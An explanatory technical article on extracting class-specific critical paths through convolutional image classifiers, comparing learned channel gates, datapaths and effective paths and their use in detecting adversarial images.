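# Class-specific critical paths through convolutional networks: extraction, explanation and detection

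## Convolutional classifiers and the idea of a critical path

In research on image classifiers, a critical path is the set of units, usually a small part of a trained convolutional neural network, that carries the network's decision on one image. Researchers began extracting such paths in 2018 and have since pooled the paths of many images into one path per class. They use the results to explain why a network gave an image its label and to catch images whose label is probably wrong. Both uses rest on a stronger idea, that each class has its own route through the network, so that a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a truck depend on largely different units. This idea has to be tested empirically, and the result depends a good deal on how one defines a path.

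### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides a set of filters across this grid. Each filter is a small block of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias.

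Suppose a two-by-two filter has weights of −1 in the left column and +1 in the right, and a bias of zero. For a patch whose left pixels are both 0.1 and whose right pixels are 0.9 and 0.8, the weighted sum is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.5. For the mirror image, it is −1.5. The filter therefore responds to edges that run from dark to bright, left to right.

Next, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The 1.5 stays the same and the −1.5 becomes 0. The full grid of numbers that one filter produces is a channel (many papers say "feature map"), and each position in the grid is a neuron. All the neurons in a channel share one set of weights, so they detect the same feature in different places. A neuron is dead on an image if its value is zero for that image, and active otherwise.

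Later layers repeat the procedure on the channels of the layer below instead of the pixels. Layer *i* computes aⁱ = ReLU(Wⁱaⁱ⁻¹ + bⁱ), where a⁰ is the image, W holds the weights and b the biases. Early channels tend to respond to textures and simple shapes, and late ones to things like dog heads or bicycle wheels. The network usually ends with one or more fully connected layers, in which every neuron has a separate weight for every neuron in the layer below. The final layer produces one score per class.

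Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 3 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for truck become 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

### What ablation shows

The simplest way to find out what a channel contributes is to remove it. In an ablation experiment, researchers set chosen units to zero, run the same images again and record how the output changes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) did this one channel at a time on AlexNet, an early convolutional network they had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth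 hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy changed little because a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers it by only 0.06 points.

Other channels in the bed channel's layer also mattered to individual classes. When Zhou and colleagues removed channels from that layer one at a time, more than half of the removals reduced some class's accuracy by over 10%. Removing the five most damaging channels for a class reduced its accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen channels made almost no difference.

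This is good evidence that a few channels can matter a great deal to a particular class, but weaker evidence that each class has a path of its own. The bed channel was important for both hostels and bedrooms, and a channel that responded to waterfalls was also important for fountains and hot springs. These channels seem specialised for features, which several classes may share.

### Active neurons and critical ones

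A neuron's value measures how strongly its feature is present in an image, but whether that feature matters to the answer depends on the weights in later layers. The set of neurons that ReLU leaves active is therefore not enough to define the critical path. Suppose a neuron just below the final layer has the value 8 and a weight of 0.01 towards the class "dog". It adds 0.08 to the dog score. Another neuron in that layer, with a value of only 0.5 but a weight of 4, adds 2, which is twenty-five times as much.

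Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) give a real case in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They showed a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog to ResNet-101, a network of about a hundred layers, and ranked its channels by activation. The most active channel was a detector of balls, and the second most active was a detector of dogs' heads. One photograph can't show how often this happens, but the arithmetic above suggests it could be common.

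Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, prove that a dead neuron contributes nothing to the output, assuming that zero activation means a feature is missing. A critical path should therefore include only active neurons, and should leave out those that hardly affect the decision.

In most of this research, a "path" is a subnetwork with many units in each layer, rather than a single chain from input to output. Its density is the share of units it keeps, so a path that keeps 30 of a network's 200 channels has a density of 0.15.

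### The analogy with program paths

Part of the work grew out of software engineering. A compiler divides a program into basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions that run from start to finish without branching. At the end of a block, a condition may determine which block runs next. Ball and Larus (1999) describe a program path in *Programs Follow Paths* as the sequence of blocks that executes.

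Three years earlier, Ball and Larus (1996), in *Efficient Path Profiling*, showed how to count such paths with little overhead. Their example is a routine with six blocks, A to F, and six possible paths from A to F. The profiler adds small constants to a running total along certain branches, chosen so that each path ends on a different total from 0 to 5. That total determines which counter to increase. Counting whole paths is useful because counts of single steps can mislead. In one set of runs, following the busiest branch at every fork leads to the path ACDEF, which ran 60 times, and misses ABCDEF, which ran 100 times.

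In 2019, Qiu, Leng and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*. They treat neurons as the basic blocks and synapses, the weighted connections between neurons, as the jumps between blocks. Running the training images through the network produces a profile, much as running test inputs through a program does.

The analogy is seriously limited because a program skips the blocks it doesn't need, whereas an ordinary convolutional network has no branches and computes every channel for every image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *DeepXplore* when they tried to measure how thoroughly test inputs exercise a neural network. In most of the systems they examined, a single random input executed 100% of the code but pushed fewer than 10% of the neurons above their activation threshold.

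Some networks actually route their inputs. *SkipNet* (2017) describes a network that learns which layers to skip for each image, and Montello, Güldenring and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks*, review 163 publications on designs that adapt their computation to the input. Research on critical paths mostly concerns ordinary networks, where "routing" is an interpretation that someone makes after the network has run.

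The analogy with a program trace is partly defensible. A neuron with ReLU passes on a value only if its summed input is positive, so each neuron is either active or inactive. But selecting a critical path from the active neurons also requires someone to decide how much contribution is enough, because contributions vary in degree. A program trace requires no such decision because each block of code either ran or didn't.

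### Adversarial images and two measures

The main practical test for critical paths has been adversarial images, which someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies them. Small changes suffice because their effects add up over many pixels. For example, suppose a classifier multiplies 1,000 pixel values by weights of +0.1 or −0.1 and labels an image "cat" if the sum is positive. If an image scores 0.6, shifting every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the sum reduces the score by 0.001 per pixel. The total reduction is 1, so the score drops to −0.4.

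*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributes the weakness of real networks to the same near-linear behaviour. It also introduces the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the network's error. The weakness persists even in networks whose training included altered images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list two such convolutional networks. Under changes of at most 4/255 of the pixel range, ResNet-101's accuracy falls from 71.0% to 42.2%, and that of the larger ConvNeXt-L falls from 78.8% to 60.1%.

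Such a pair of images interests researchers who study paths because the two look the same but the network classifies them differently. Their computations must therefore diverge somewhere between the pixels and the scores, and a detector could look for that point.

The usual measure of a detector is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random bad input as more suspicious than a random good one. Suppose three adversarial images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three normal images score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Some studies instead report the true positive rate, which is the share of bad inputs the detector catches at a threshold that lets through a fixed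 share of normal images, such as 95%. This rate isn't interchangeable with an AUC.

The common measure for comparing two paths is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of units in both paths divided by the number in at least one. If one path consists of channels 2, 5, 7 and 9 and another of channels 5, 7, 9, 11 and 12, they share three of six channels, so the overlap is 0.5. The overlap depends strongly on density, the fraction of the network that each path keeps. Two paths that each keep a random tenth of a large network overlap by about 0.05, and two that each keep a random half overlap by about 0.33. An overlap of 0.4 would therefore be far above chance for the sparse paths but only slightly above it for the dense ones.

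### The main studies and the choices that separate them

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attached an adjustable gate to every channel and learned a set of gate values for each image. Liu and colleagues (2018) built their visual tool to compare the paths of normal and adversarial images. Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, selected filters for a whole class at once to reduce a network to a small detector of that class. Qiu and colleagues (2019) introduced the effective path, which they trace backwards from the predicted class. Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Ptolemy*, turned that approach into a software and hardware system that checks inputs while the network runs. Khakzar and colleagues (2021) examined whether the paths found by earlier methods reflect what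 matters in the image. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, used paths to judge how varied a set of test images is. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, extended detection to random noise and to images of a different kind from those the network was trained on.

These studies build their paths from different units. Wang, Liu, Yu and their colleagues select channels; Khakzar, Gan, Xie and their colleagues select neurons; and Qiu and colleagues select neurons together with synapses. Only Zhao and colleagues' path is a chain rather than a subnetwork, with one neuron per layer (in a convolutional layer, the average of one channel). The choice of unit affects any claim about classes. If a dog moves from the left of a photograph to the right, much the same channels will respond, but different neurons within them will. Two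 images of one class can therefore look more alike when compared by channels than by neurons.

The criterion for "critical" varies. Wang and colleagues define critical channels as those whose removal would ruin the network's performance, yet their procedure looks for a small set that preserves the prediction. These criteria can select different channels. If two channels both detect dog ears and either would be enough, a set that preserves the prediction needs only one of them, but removing each on its own would identify neither as critical.

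Other methods give each unit a contribution score, which estimates how much the unit changes the output. Khakzar and colleagues multiply a neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Xie and colleagues divide the class score among the neurons of each layer, working backwards from the output. Zhao and colleagues depart furthest from the original idea by changing a path at random, one neuron at a time, and keeping each change that makes known anomalies stand out better. The resulting path is good at exposing anomalies, but that doesn't show that the network's decision depends on it.

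The next step is to choose which units belong to the path. Suppose four units have contributions of 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. A rule that keeps the fewest units which together supply at least half of the total keeps two. A fixed cut-off of 0.8 keeps three, and a rule that keeps the top quarter keeps one. All three types of rule occur in the literature. Papers also differ in what they mean by "sparsity". Wang and colleagues use it for the share of units kept, and Khakzar and colleagues for the share removed, so a path that keeps a tenth of the network has a sparsity of 10% in one paper and 90% in the other.

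Finding a path for a whole class requires combining many images. Qiu and colleagues, and later Gan and colleagues, take the union of the images' paths, while Xie and colleagues first group the paths of a class into clusters of similar ones. Yu and colleagues average over the images of a class before they select anything. A union never shrinks as images are added, and it records which units appeared in any path but not which appeared together. Counting single steps in a program loses the same kind of information, so Ball and Larus counted whole routes instead.

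## Learning a gate for every channel

The path for a whole class is built from paths for single images, which Wang and colleagues extract with a procedure called Distillation Guided Routing. The procedure gives each channel a gate, a number that multiplies every value in the channel. A gate of 1 leaves the channel unchanged, 0.5 halves it and 0 removes it. For each image, the procedure keeps the network's weights frozen and searches for gates that are mostly zero but still lead the network to the same answer. The resulting list of gate values is the image's critical data routing path, or CDRP.

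VGG-16, the network used in the main experiments, has 4,224 channels across 13 convolutional layers, so its path is a list of 4,224 numbers. An earlier design, the Feedback Network, has a gate for every neuron, or about 13 million gates for VGG-16. The shorter list is much easier to compute and compare, but it loses the location of each feature.

### The objective

For an image x, the procedure chooses the gates λ₁ to λₙ that minimise

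L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ), with every λ at least 0.

Here Λ is the list of all gates, f(x) is the vector of class probabilities (p₁, p₂, …) from the full network, and f(x; Λ) is the vector (q₁, q₂, …) from the gated network. L is the cross-entropy between the two, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ.

Suppose the full network gives dog 0.80, cat 0.15 and truck 0.05. If the gated network gives the same probabilities, the cross-entropy is 0.61, its lowest possible value for this image. If the gated network gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the cross-entropy rises to 0.64. If it gives 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, making cat the most likely class, the cross-entropy rises to 1.46.

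The formula uses the full network's own output as the target, not the true label. The idea comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. If the network labels a cat as a dog, the procedure looks for the channels that sustain the answer "dog", which makes it suitable for explaining mistakes. Because it doesn't need the true label, it also works on new, unlabelled images.

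The second term penalizes open gates. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.05, so a fully open gate adds 0.05 to the total loss. In the example above, if removing a channel raised the cross-entropy from 0.61 to 0.64, the total loss would still fall, because the 0.03 increase is smaller than the 0.05 reduction in the penalty.

Wang and colleagues rule out negative gates because these would reverse the sign of a channel's values and push the network into a state it never normally enters. They allow gates above 1 so that the remaining channels can make up for the missing ones, with a cap of 10 for numerical stability. A path can therefore contain amplified channels. The procedure checks that the prediction stays the same with the learned gate values, but the prediction might change if the selected channels all returned to their normal strength. This matters when someone later applies a threshold to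 turn the gate values into a yes-or-no list.

### Thirty steps on one image

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the image through the full network and record its probabilities and its top class.
2. Set every gate to 1.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective for each gate, which is the gradient of the cross-entropy plus 0.05 for any gate above zero.
4. Move each gate against its gradient, with a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, and then clip it to the range from 0 to 10.
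5. Run the gated network. If the top class is unchanged and the objective is the lowest so far, save the gates.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been 30 updates.

If no update preserves the top class, the procedure resets all the gates to 1, and the whole network becomes the path.

All gates fall by the same amount in the first update. With every gate at 1, the gated network is identical to the full one, so the cross-entropy is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and only the penalty changes the gates. The gates start to differ once this uniform shrinking has changed the probabilities, because the cross-entropy then counteracts the penalty on the gates that the prediction depends on.

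The saving rule also heavily favours small gates. The penalty on VGG-16 starts at 0.05 × 4,224, or about 211, while a network that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 classes would have a cross-entropy of only 6.9. Among the updates that keep the top class, the rule will therefore nearly always pick one whose gates have a small sum, even if another reproduces the remaining probabilities better.

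A calculation that Wang and colleagues don't make shows how much the size of a path depends on the settings. Take a gate that has no effect on the cross-entropy, for example because its channel is zero everywhere on this image. The penalty alone moves this gate, with a constant gradient of 0.05. Under the standard momentum rule, as in the documentation of PyTorch's *SGD*, a widely used implementation of gradient descent, each update computes a velocity equal to 0.9 times the previous velocity plus the gradient. The gate then falls by the learning rate times this velocity. The first update lowers it by 0.005, the second by 0.0095 and the third by about 0.0136. After n updates, until it reaches zero, its value is

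1 − 0.05n + 0.45(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This gives 0.79 after 10 updates, 0.40 after 20 and 0.026 after 28. The gate reaches zero at update 29, one before the end.

So even a completely irrelevant channel only just leaves the path in time. If the procedure stopped after 25 updates, its gate would still be at 0.17. After all 30 updates, the gate would be at 0.47 with half the penalty, or at 0.85 with the full penalty but no momentum. Twice the penalty would close it by update 18. A channel that works against the prediction can close sooner, because the cross-entropy and the penalty then both push its gate towards zero. But if every channel with a gate above zero counts as critical, as in Wang and colleagues' illustration of the method, modest changes to the settings could fill the path with irrelevant channels. A higher threshold would reduce the problem, but it would add another setting to choose.

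Khakzar and colleagues found that the gates' starting value matters too. The same difficulty persists in newer work on language models, where researchers learn masks over a network's connections to isolate the part responsible for some behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists the penalty weight, learning rate and initial mask as settings that these methods introduce. A density therefore depends on both the network and the way it was searched.

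### How small the paths are

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They compared it with two greedy procedures that remove channels or weights in rounds. Each round ranks what remains, by weight size in one procedure and activation size in the other, and removes the lowest 2%. Both procedures stop when the network's top class changes.

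The paper's supplementary material repeats the comparison on AlexNet and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, with the same settings. The table gives the average density and the top-5 accuracy, which is the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Network | Method | Density | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Full network | 100% | 89.99% |
| VGG-16 | Greedy, by weight | 89.2% | 85.42% |
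| VGG-16 | Greedy, by activation | 88.8% | 84.85% |
| VGG-16 | Learned gates | 13.5% | 88.54% |
| AlexNet | Full network | 100% | 78.65% |
| AlexNet | Greedy, by weight | 93.2% | 73.68% |
| AlexNet | Greedy, by activation | 88.1% | 71.71% |
| AlexNet | Learned gates | 22.4% | 77.21% |
| ResNet-50 | Full network | 100% | 92.58% |
| ResNet-50 | Greedy, by activation | 72.3% | 87.32% |
| ResNet-50 | Learned gates | 12.0% | 89.14% |

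On VGG-16, the learned path keeps about 570 of the 4,224 channels, and the share it keeps varies by 4.2 percentage points either way. If 4.2 points is the standard deviation over images, at most about one image in 400 can have a path that includes every channel, so the method must rarely fall back to the whole network.

Top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest score belongs to the true class, is 70.79% for VGG-16 under every method. The selection rule keeps only gates that preserve the top class, so each image's prediction stays the same whether or not it was correct. The accuracy therefore isn't evidence that the paths are good.

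Top-5 accuracy is more informative, but the same rule accounts for most of it, because an image with the right top class also counts as a top-5 success. The rest is the share of images whose true class ranks second to fifth. This share is 89.99 − 70.79 = 19.20% for the full VGG-16 and 17.75% for the learned paths, so the paths retain about 92% of these successes, net of any new ones. The greedy paths retain 76% and 73%, even though they keep over six times as many channels. The learned paths retain 94% on AlexNet but only 80% on ResNet-50. They seem to preserve much of the network's ranking of classes as well as its top prediction, though less of the ranking in ResNet-50, the deepest of the three networks.

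The comparison with the greedy methods probably exaggerates how redundant their 89% paths are. A greedy run stops when the top class first changes, whereas the gate procedure can pass through gates that give the wrong class and recover later. Unlike the greedy methods, it can also amplify the channels it keeps. The gap in density shows that a far smaller sufficient set exists than the one greedy removal finds. It is weaker evidence that learned gates identify the important channels better than activation size does, because the methods differ in more than how they rank channels.

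The three densities also cover different parts of the networks. Wang and colleagues gate the output of every convolutional layer in VGG-16 (13 layers) and AlexNet (five layers). In ResNet-50, they gate only the outputs of the 16 bottleneck blocks, each of which contains several convolutional layers. The channels inside a block have no gates, so a density of 12% doesn't mean that 88% of ResNet-50 is unnecessary for an image.

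### Removing the critical channels

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the channels on a path are necessary as well as sufficient. Using the full VGG-16, they switched off parts of each image's path and left the other channels unchanged. Removing the 1% of critical channels with the largest gates lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84 percentage points, to about 37%, and top-5 accuracy by 26.92 points. These were only 0.13% of all channels, or five or six out of 4,224. Removing the whole path brought accuracy close to zero.

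This is the strongest result for the method because the selection rule doesn't guarantee it, since the procedure never tests the network with only the other channels active. Wang and colleagues don't report a control in which they removed the same number of random channels, but removing five or six would probably have had little effect, because Zhou and colleagues found almost no effect from removing up to ten at random in AlexNet.

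The missing control matters more for the whole path, because removing 570 random channels might also do serious damage. The greedy runs suggest this, since they changed the top class after removing only about 11% of the network, even though they removed the smallest weights or activations first. Near-zero accuracy after removing 13.5% of the channels is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

Wang and colleagues also removed critical channels in the opposite order, starting with the smallest gates. They plot the results without giving figures, and they describe the damage from removing a small fraction of the path as severe in both orders. They report the same for AlexNet and ResNet-50. If the size of a gate measures importance, the network should tolerate losing many more channels when those with the smallest gates are removed first. If both orders do similar damage, being on the path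 matters, but the gate values are a poor guide to which channels on it matter most.

In these experiments, each image has its own set of channels removed from the network. The fall in accuracy so supports the claim that individual predictions depend on a few channels, but it doesn't show whether the predictions for two images of dogs depend on the same ones.

More recent methods include the test of necessity in the search. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes an objective with three parts: the selected subnetwork should reproduce the original output, it should be small, and the rest of the network should perform poorly. The third part pushes the rest of the network towards equal probabilities for all labels. Distillation Guided Routing optimizes only for the first two and tests necessity afterwards by ablation.

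Methods for switching units off have also changed. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) contrasts traditional ablation, which sets a unit's value to zero, with patching, which replaces it with the unit's value from a different input. Zero is unusual for a channel that is normally active, so some of the damage from zeroing it may come from the unusual value rather than from the loss of the channel's information.

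### Datapaths as a choice of subset

Liu and colleagues arrived at a similar problem while building their tool for comparing normal and adversarial images. They define a datapath as the critical neurons and their connections, and look for the smallest set of neurons that keeps the original prediction. In symbols, they choose the set S that minimises

(p(x) − p(x; S))² + c|S|²,

where p(x) is the full network's prediction, p(x; S) is the prediction from the neurons in S alone, |S| is the number of neurons in S, and c sets the balance between the two terms. This objective, too, needs no true label. It differs from that of Wang and colleagues in using a squared difference instead of cross-entropy, and in counting units instead of adding up gate values.

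A network with n units has 2ⁿ subsets, too many to search when the network is large. Liu and colleagues first split the problem by layer, choosing units in one layer while leaving the others intact. They then choose whole channels instead of neurons, which reduces the candidates in a layer from millions to thousands. Instead of either keeping or dropping each channel, they give it a score z between 0 and 1. To estimate a channel's effect on the prediction, q, they multiply its activations by the matching gradients and add up the products. This estimate needs only one gradient calculation, and a standard numerical optimiser then finds the scores.

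With these shortcuts, the method selects channels in each layer as if every other layer were complete, so the combined selections are not guaranteed to preserve the prediction. Distillation Guided Routing applies all its gates at once, so it does check whether the combined selections preserve the prediction.

The final approximation also changes the penalty from the square of the summed scores to the sum of their squares. If the q values in a layer have a positive total, setting the derivative of the resulting formula to zero gives each channel a score equal to its q times a constant for that layer, cut off at 0 and 1. For three channels with q values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.02, and the paper's setting of c = 0.1/3², the scores are 1, 0.95 and 0.06. The original search for the smallest sufficient set has therefore become a ranking by activation times gradient. This may be a sensible ranking, and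 on the photograph of the sheepdog it kept the irrelevant ball detector out of the top five channels. But it scores each channel separately, so two channels that duplicate each other will both score highly.

In an extended version of the paper with the same title, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) moved closer to the method of Wang and colleagues. They replaced |S|² with |S|, which makes a small set easier to reach, and learned the scores for all layers together by gradient descent. Each extraction takes a few minutes.

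They also found that the smallest sufficient set is not always unique. They extracted two datapaths for the same picture of a deer from a six-layer network they had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The two were about equally good, with objective values less than 0.127 apart, but each contained a different channel that detected a deer's head. Since one image can have two such paths, two images can have different paths even when the network processes them in much the same way.

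Distillation Guided Routing avoids part of this problem because it always starts with all gates at 1 and makes no random choices. Two channels with identical values and identical outgoing weights would get the same gradient at every update and finish with the same gate. The result is repeatable, but it isn't the only good one, because the penalty is the same whether two such channels have gates of 0.5 each or one has a gate of 1 and the other 0.

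Cao and colleagues address this by adding a term that penalises the distance between the paths of the images being compared. They extract one path first and then steer the later ones towards it, so that the paths share channels wherever the choice of channel is otherwise free. But some of the overlap then comes from the method, so a high overlap between two images' paths is weaker evidence that the network itself uses a common route.

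To compare this version with Distillation Guided Routing, they used ResNet-101 and sets of three images: a normal image, its adversarial version, and a normal image from the class that the network wrongly chose. They looked for cases in which, over the last eight layers, the adversarial image's path moved steadily away from the original image's path, relative to its distance from the wrong-class image's path. For each adversarial image, they checked the five images of the wrong class with the most similar paths. On a set of 100 classes, an average of 0.209 of these five comparisons (about 4%) showed the pattern, against 0.123 (about 2.5%) for Distillation Guided Routing. The pattern is rare under both methods. It is more common under the new version, though the added term may produce some of the improvement by drawing the paths together.

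## Tracing contributions back from the predicted class

The effective path method of Qiu and colleagues needs only one ordinary run of the network per image, whereas learning gates takes dozens. It records every neuron's value during that run, then works backwards from the predicted class. At each layer, it keeps the inputs that supplied most of the value of the neurons already kept. The method doesn't require choosing a learning rate or starting point, and it marks each neuron and synapse as on or off the path rather than producing gate values.

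### The algorithm on one layer

The method has one setting, θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1:

1. Run the image through the network and record the value of every neuron.
2. In the last layer, keep only the neuron of the predicted class.
3. Multiply the activation of each of its inputs by the weight of the connecting synapse, and rank the products from largest to smallest.
4. Go down the ranking and keep inputs until their products add up to at least θ times the neuron's value.
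5. Do the same for every neuron just kept, layer by layer, down to the first layer.

In symbols, for a neuron whose value before ReLU is n, with input activations a and weights w, step 4 finds the smallest set K of inputs for which

Σ aₖwₖ ≥ θn, summed over the inputs k in K.

The path consists of all the kept neurons and the synapses that connect them. Here is one neuron with four inputs and a bias of zero:

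| Input | Activation | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.30 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.90. With θ at 0.5, the target is 0.45, and B reaches it alone. With θ at 0.9, the target is 0.81, and B falls just short, so the method also keeps A. Together, A and B contribute 1.10, which exceeds the neuron's total of 0.90 because C's product is negative. Even with θ at 1, the method keeps only A and B and leaves out D, although D's product is positive. θ is therefore not the share of the evidence that a path covers.

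After the first layer, ReLU guarantees that no activation is negative, so every kept input is active and has a positive weight.

Qiu and colleagues use θ = 0.5 by default, partly to save storage. A path at θ = 0.3 is about a tenth as large as one at θ = 1, but changing θ has much less effect on the detection of adversarial images.

### Receptive fields and shared weights

A neuron in a convolutional layer receives input only from its receptive field, a small patch of the layer below, so the method ranks only the products within that patch. In the second layer of VGG-16, for example, a filter covers 3 × 3 positions in each of 64 channels, which gives each neuron 576 products to rank.

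Because a filter's weights are the same at every position, that layer has only 36,864 weights but about 1.85 billion synapses. If the path keeps two neurons in the same channel at different positions, their synapses are different but may use the same weights. Qiu and colleagues therefore record synapses and weights separately. A weight belongs to the path if any of its synapses does, so a path's density is higher when measured in weights than in synapses.

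Two images can also look more alike when compared by weights than by synapses, just as they can by channels than by neurons.

### What the trace doesn't guarantee

The gate procedure runs the gated network and checks that the top class is unchanged. The effective path has no such check, and its rule guarantees little about the network as a whole. If the network ran with only the synapses on the path, each kept neuron in the first layer would retain at least a fraction θ of its value. In the second layer, the guaranteed fraction falls to θ², because the inputs have already shrunk. For AlexNet's eight layers and θ = 0.5, the guaranteed fraction of the class score is only 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, even ignoring complications such as biases. The real fraction is probably much higher, since the path also drops the inputs that lower each neuron's value.

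The network would still make the same prediction with only the path kept, but for the trivial reason that the path contains no synapses into the neurons of the other classes, so those classes would get no support from the image. Testing whether the path alone gives the right answer is therefore uninformative unless one restores these connections.

When Qiu and colleagues removed parts of the path they had merged from all training images, accuracy dropped immediately. This suggests that those parts are necessary, but the experiment needs the same random control as the ablations of learned gates.

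The missing negative contributions are a more basic problem. In the table above, C lowers the neuron's value by 0.30, but no value of θ would select it, because adding a negative product only moves the sum further from the target. If a small change to the image reduces C's contribution to zero, the neuron's value rises from 0.90 to 1.20, and the targets rise to 0.60 and 1.08. The method still keeps B alone at θ = 0.5, and A and B at θ = 0.9. An attack could therefore raise a score by a third without changing this part of the path.

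Evidence against a class matters in ordinary images too. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) give the example of a handwritten 1 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It is a 1 partly because it has a vertical stroke and partly because it lacks the horizontal bar at the top that would make it a 7. A neuron that detects such a bar might have a negative weight towards "1". If the bar is faint, the neuron counts against "1" and the effective path omits it. If there is no bar, the neuron outputs zero, so there is no contribution to trace.

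### How long it takes

Qiu and colleagues timed their method against their own run of the gate procedure. The times are seconds per image.

| Network | Full effective path | Last layers only | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.43 | 0.43 | 106.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.32 | 0.83 | 406.3 |

The full trace is 74 times faster than learning gates on AlexNet, but only six times faster on ResNet-50. Depth slows the trace because every kept neuron needs its own ranking, and each ranking can add more neurons in the next layer down.

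Some of the gap in running time may come from the implementation rather than the methods. If the gate procedure made its standard 30 updates, 106 seconds on AlexNet is about 3.5 seconds per update, which is very slow for one forward and one backward pass through a network of that size.

The partial trace stops after a few layers. On AlexNet, three layers were enough to detect every kind of adversarial image tested, and detecting random noise required a fourth. Stopping early is convenient for a detector, but a trace through the last three of eight layers doesn't reach the pixels, so its success can't show that routes from the pixels to the class exist.

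### Ptolemy's shortcuts

A system that checks images as it classifies them needs an even faster method. Gan and colleagues found that a plain software version of the trace took 15.4 times as long as classification on AlexNet, and 50.7 times as long on ResNet-50. Fewer than 5% of neurons are usually on the path, even at θ = 0.9, so the trace adds at most about 30% more arithmetic on AlexNet. The delay comes mostly from sorting and adding up products, which is much harder to do in parallel than classification. Storing every product until the trace begins also increases memory use by a factor of 9 to 420.

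Their system, Ptolemy, offers several ways to reduce this overhead. One is to extract the path forward instead of backward. A backward trace can't start until the network has produced an answer, but forward extraction picks the neurons with the largest values in each layer as soon as that layer is finished. The next layer can run at the same time, which hides most of the delay.

The drawback of forward extraction is that the most active neurons aren't always the critical ones. Gan and colleagues illustrate the backward trace with a layer whose five activations are 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.1. The weights into the neuron of interest are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.09 and 2.1, so the products are 0.06, 0.08, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.21, which sum to 0.46. At θ = 0.6, the backward trace keeps the inputs with activations 0.1 and 1.0, which together contribute 0.30. Picking the two most active inputs would instead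 keep those with activations 1.0 and 0.4 and miss the largest contributor, which is the least active input. Forward extraction is thus closer to a list of active neurons than to a critical path in the original sense.

Another shortcut replaces the running total with an absolute threshold. The hardware compares each product with a fixed number during computation and stores the result as a single bit, which removes the sorting and most of the storage. However, the threshold no longer depends on the neuron's own value. With a threshold of 0.1, a neuron that gets its value from ten products of 0.05 would keep no inputs.

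Gan and colleagues simulated an accelerator chip with extra circuits for sorting and storage, which enlarge it by 5.2%. The table gives the total time relative to classification alone, with θ at 0.5 where it applies. The mixed variant uses absolute thresholds in the first half of the network and running totals in the second.

| Variant | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, running total | 12.3 | 195.4 |
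| Backward, mixed | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Backward, absolute threshold | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Forward, absolute threshold | 1.02 | 2.1 |

The paper's headline figure of about 2% extra time, shown in the bottom left entry, is for AlexNet on this special hardware. On ResNet-18, the same variant roughly doubles the time. The hidden work also still uses energy, raising AlexNet's energy use by 16%. On AlexNet, the forward variant detects adversarial images slightly less well than the effective path, with an average AUC 0.03 lower.

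Tracing fewer layers saves nearly as much without changing how the method chooses neurons. On AlexNet, a backward trace with running totals takes 12.3 times as long as classification if it covers all eight layers, but only 1.1 times as long if it covers the last three, and detection is almost as good. Forward extraction already overlaps with classification, so skipping early layers saves no time, but it does save 8.4% of the energy.

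### Dividing the class score among neurons

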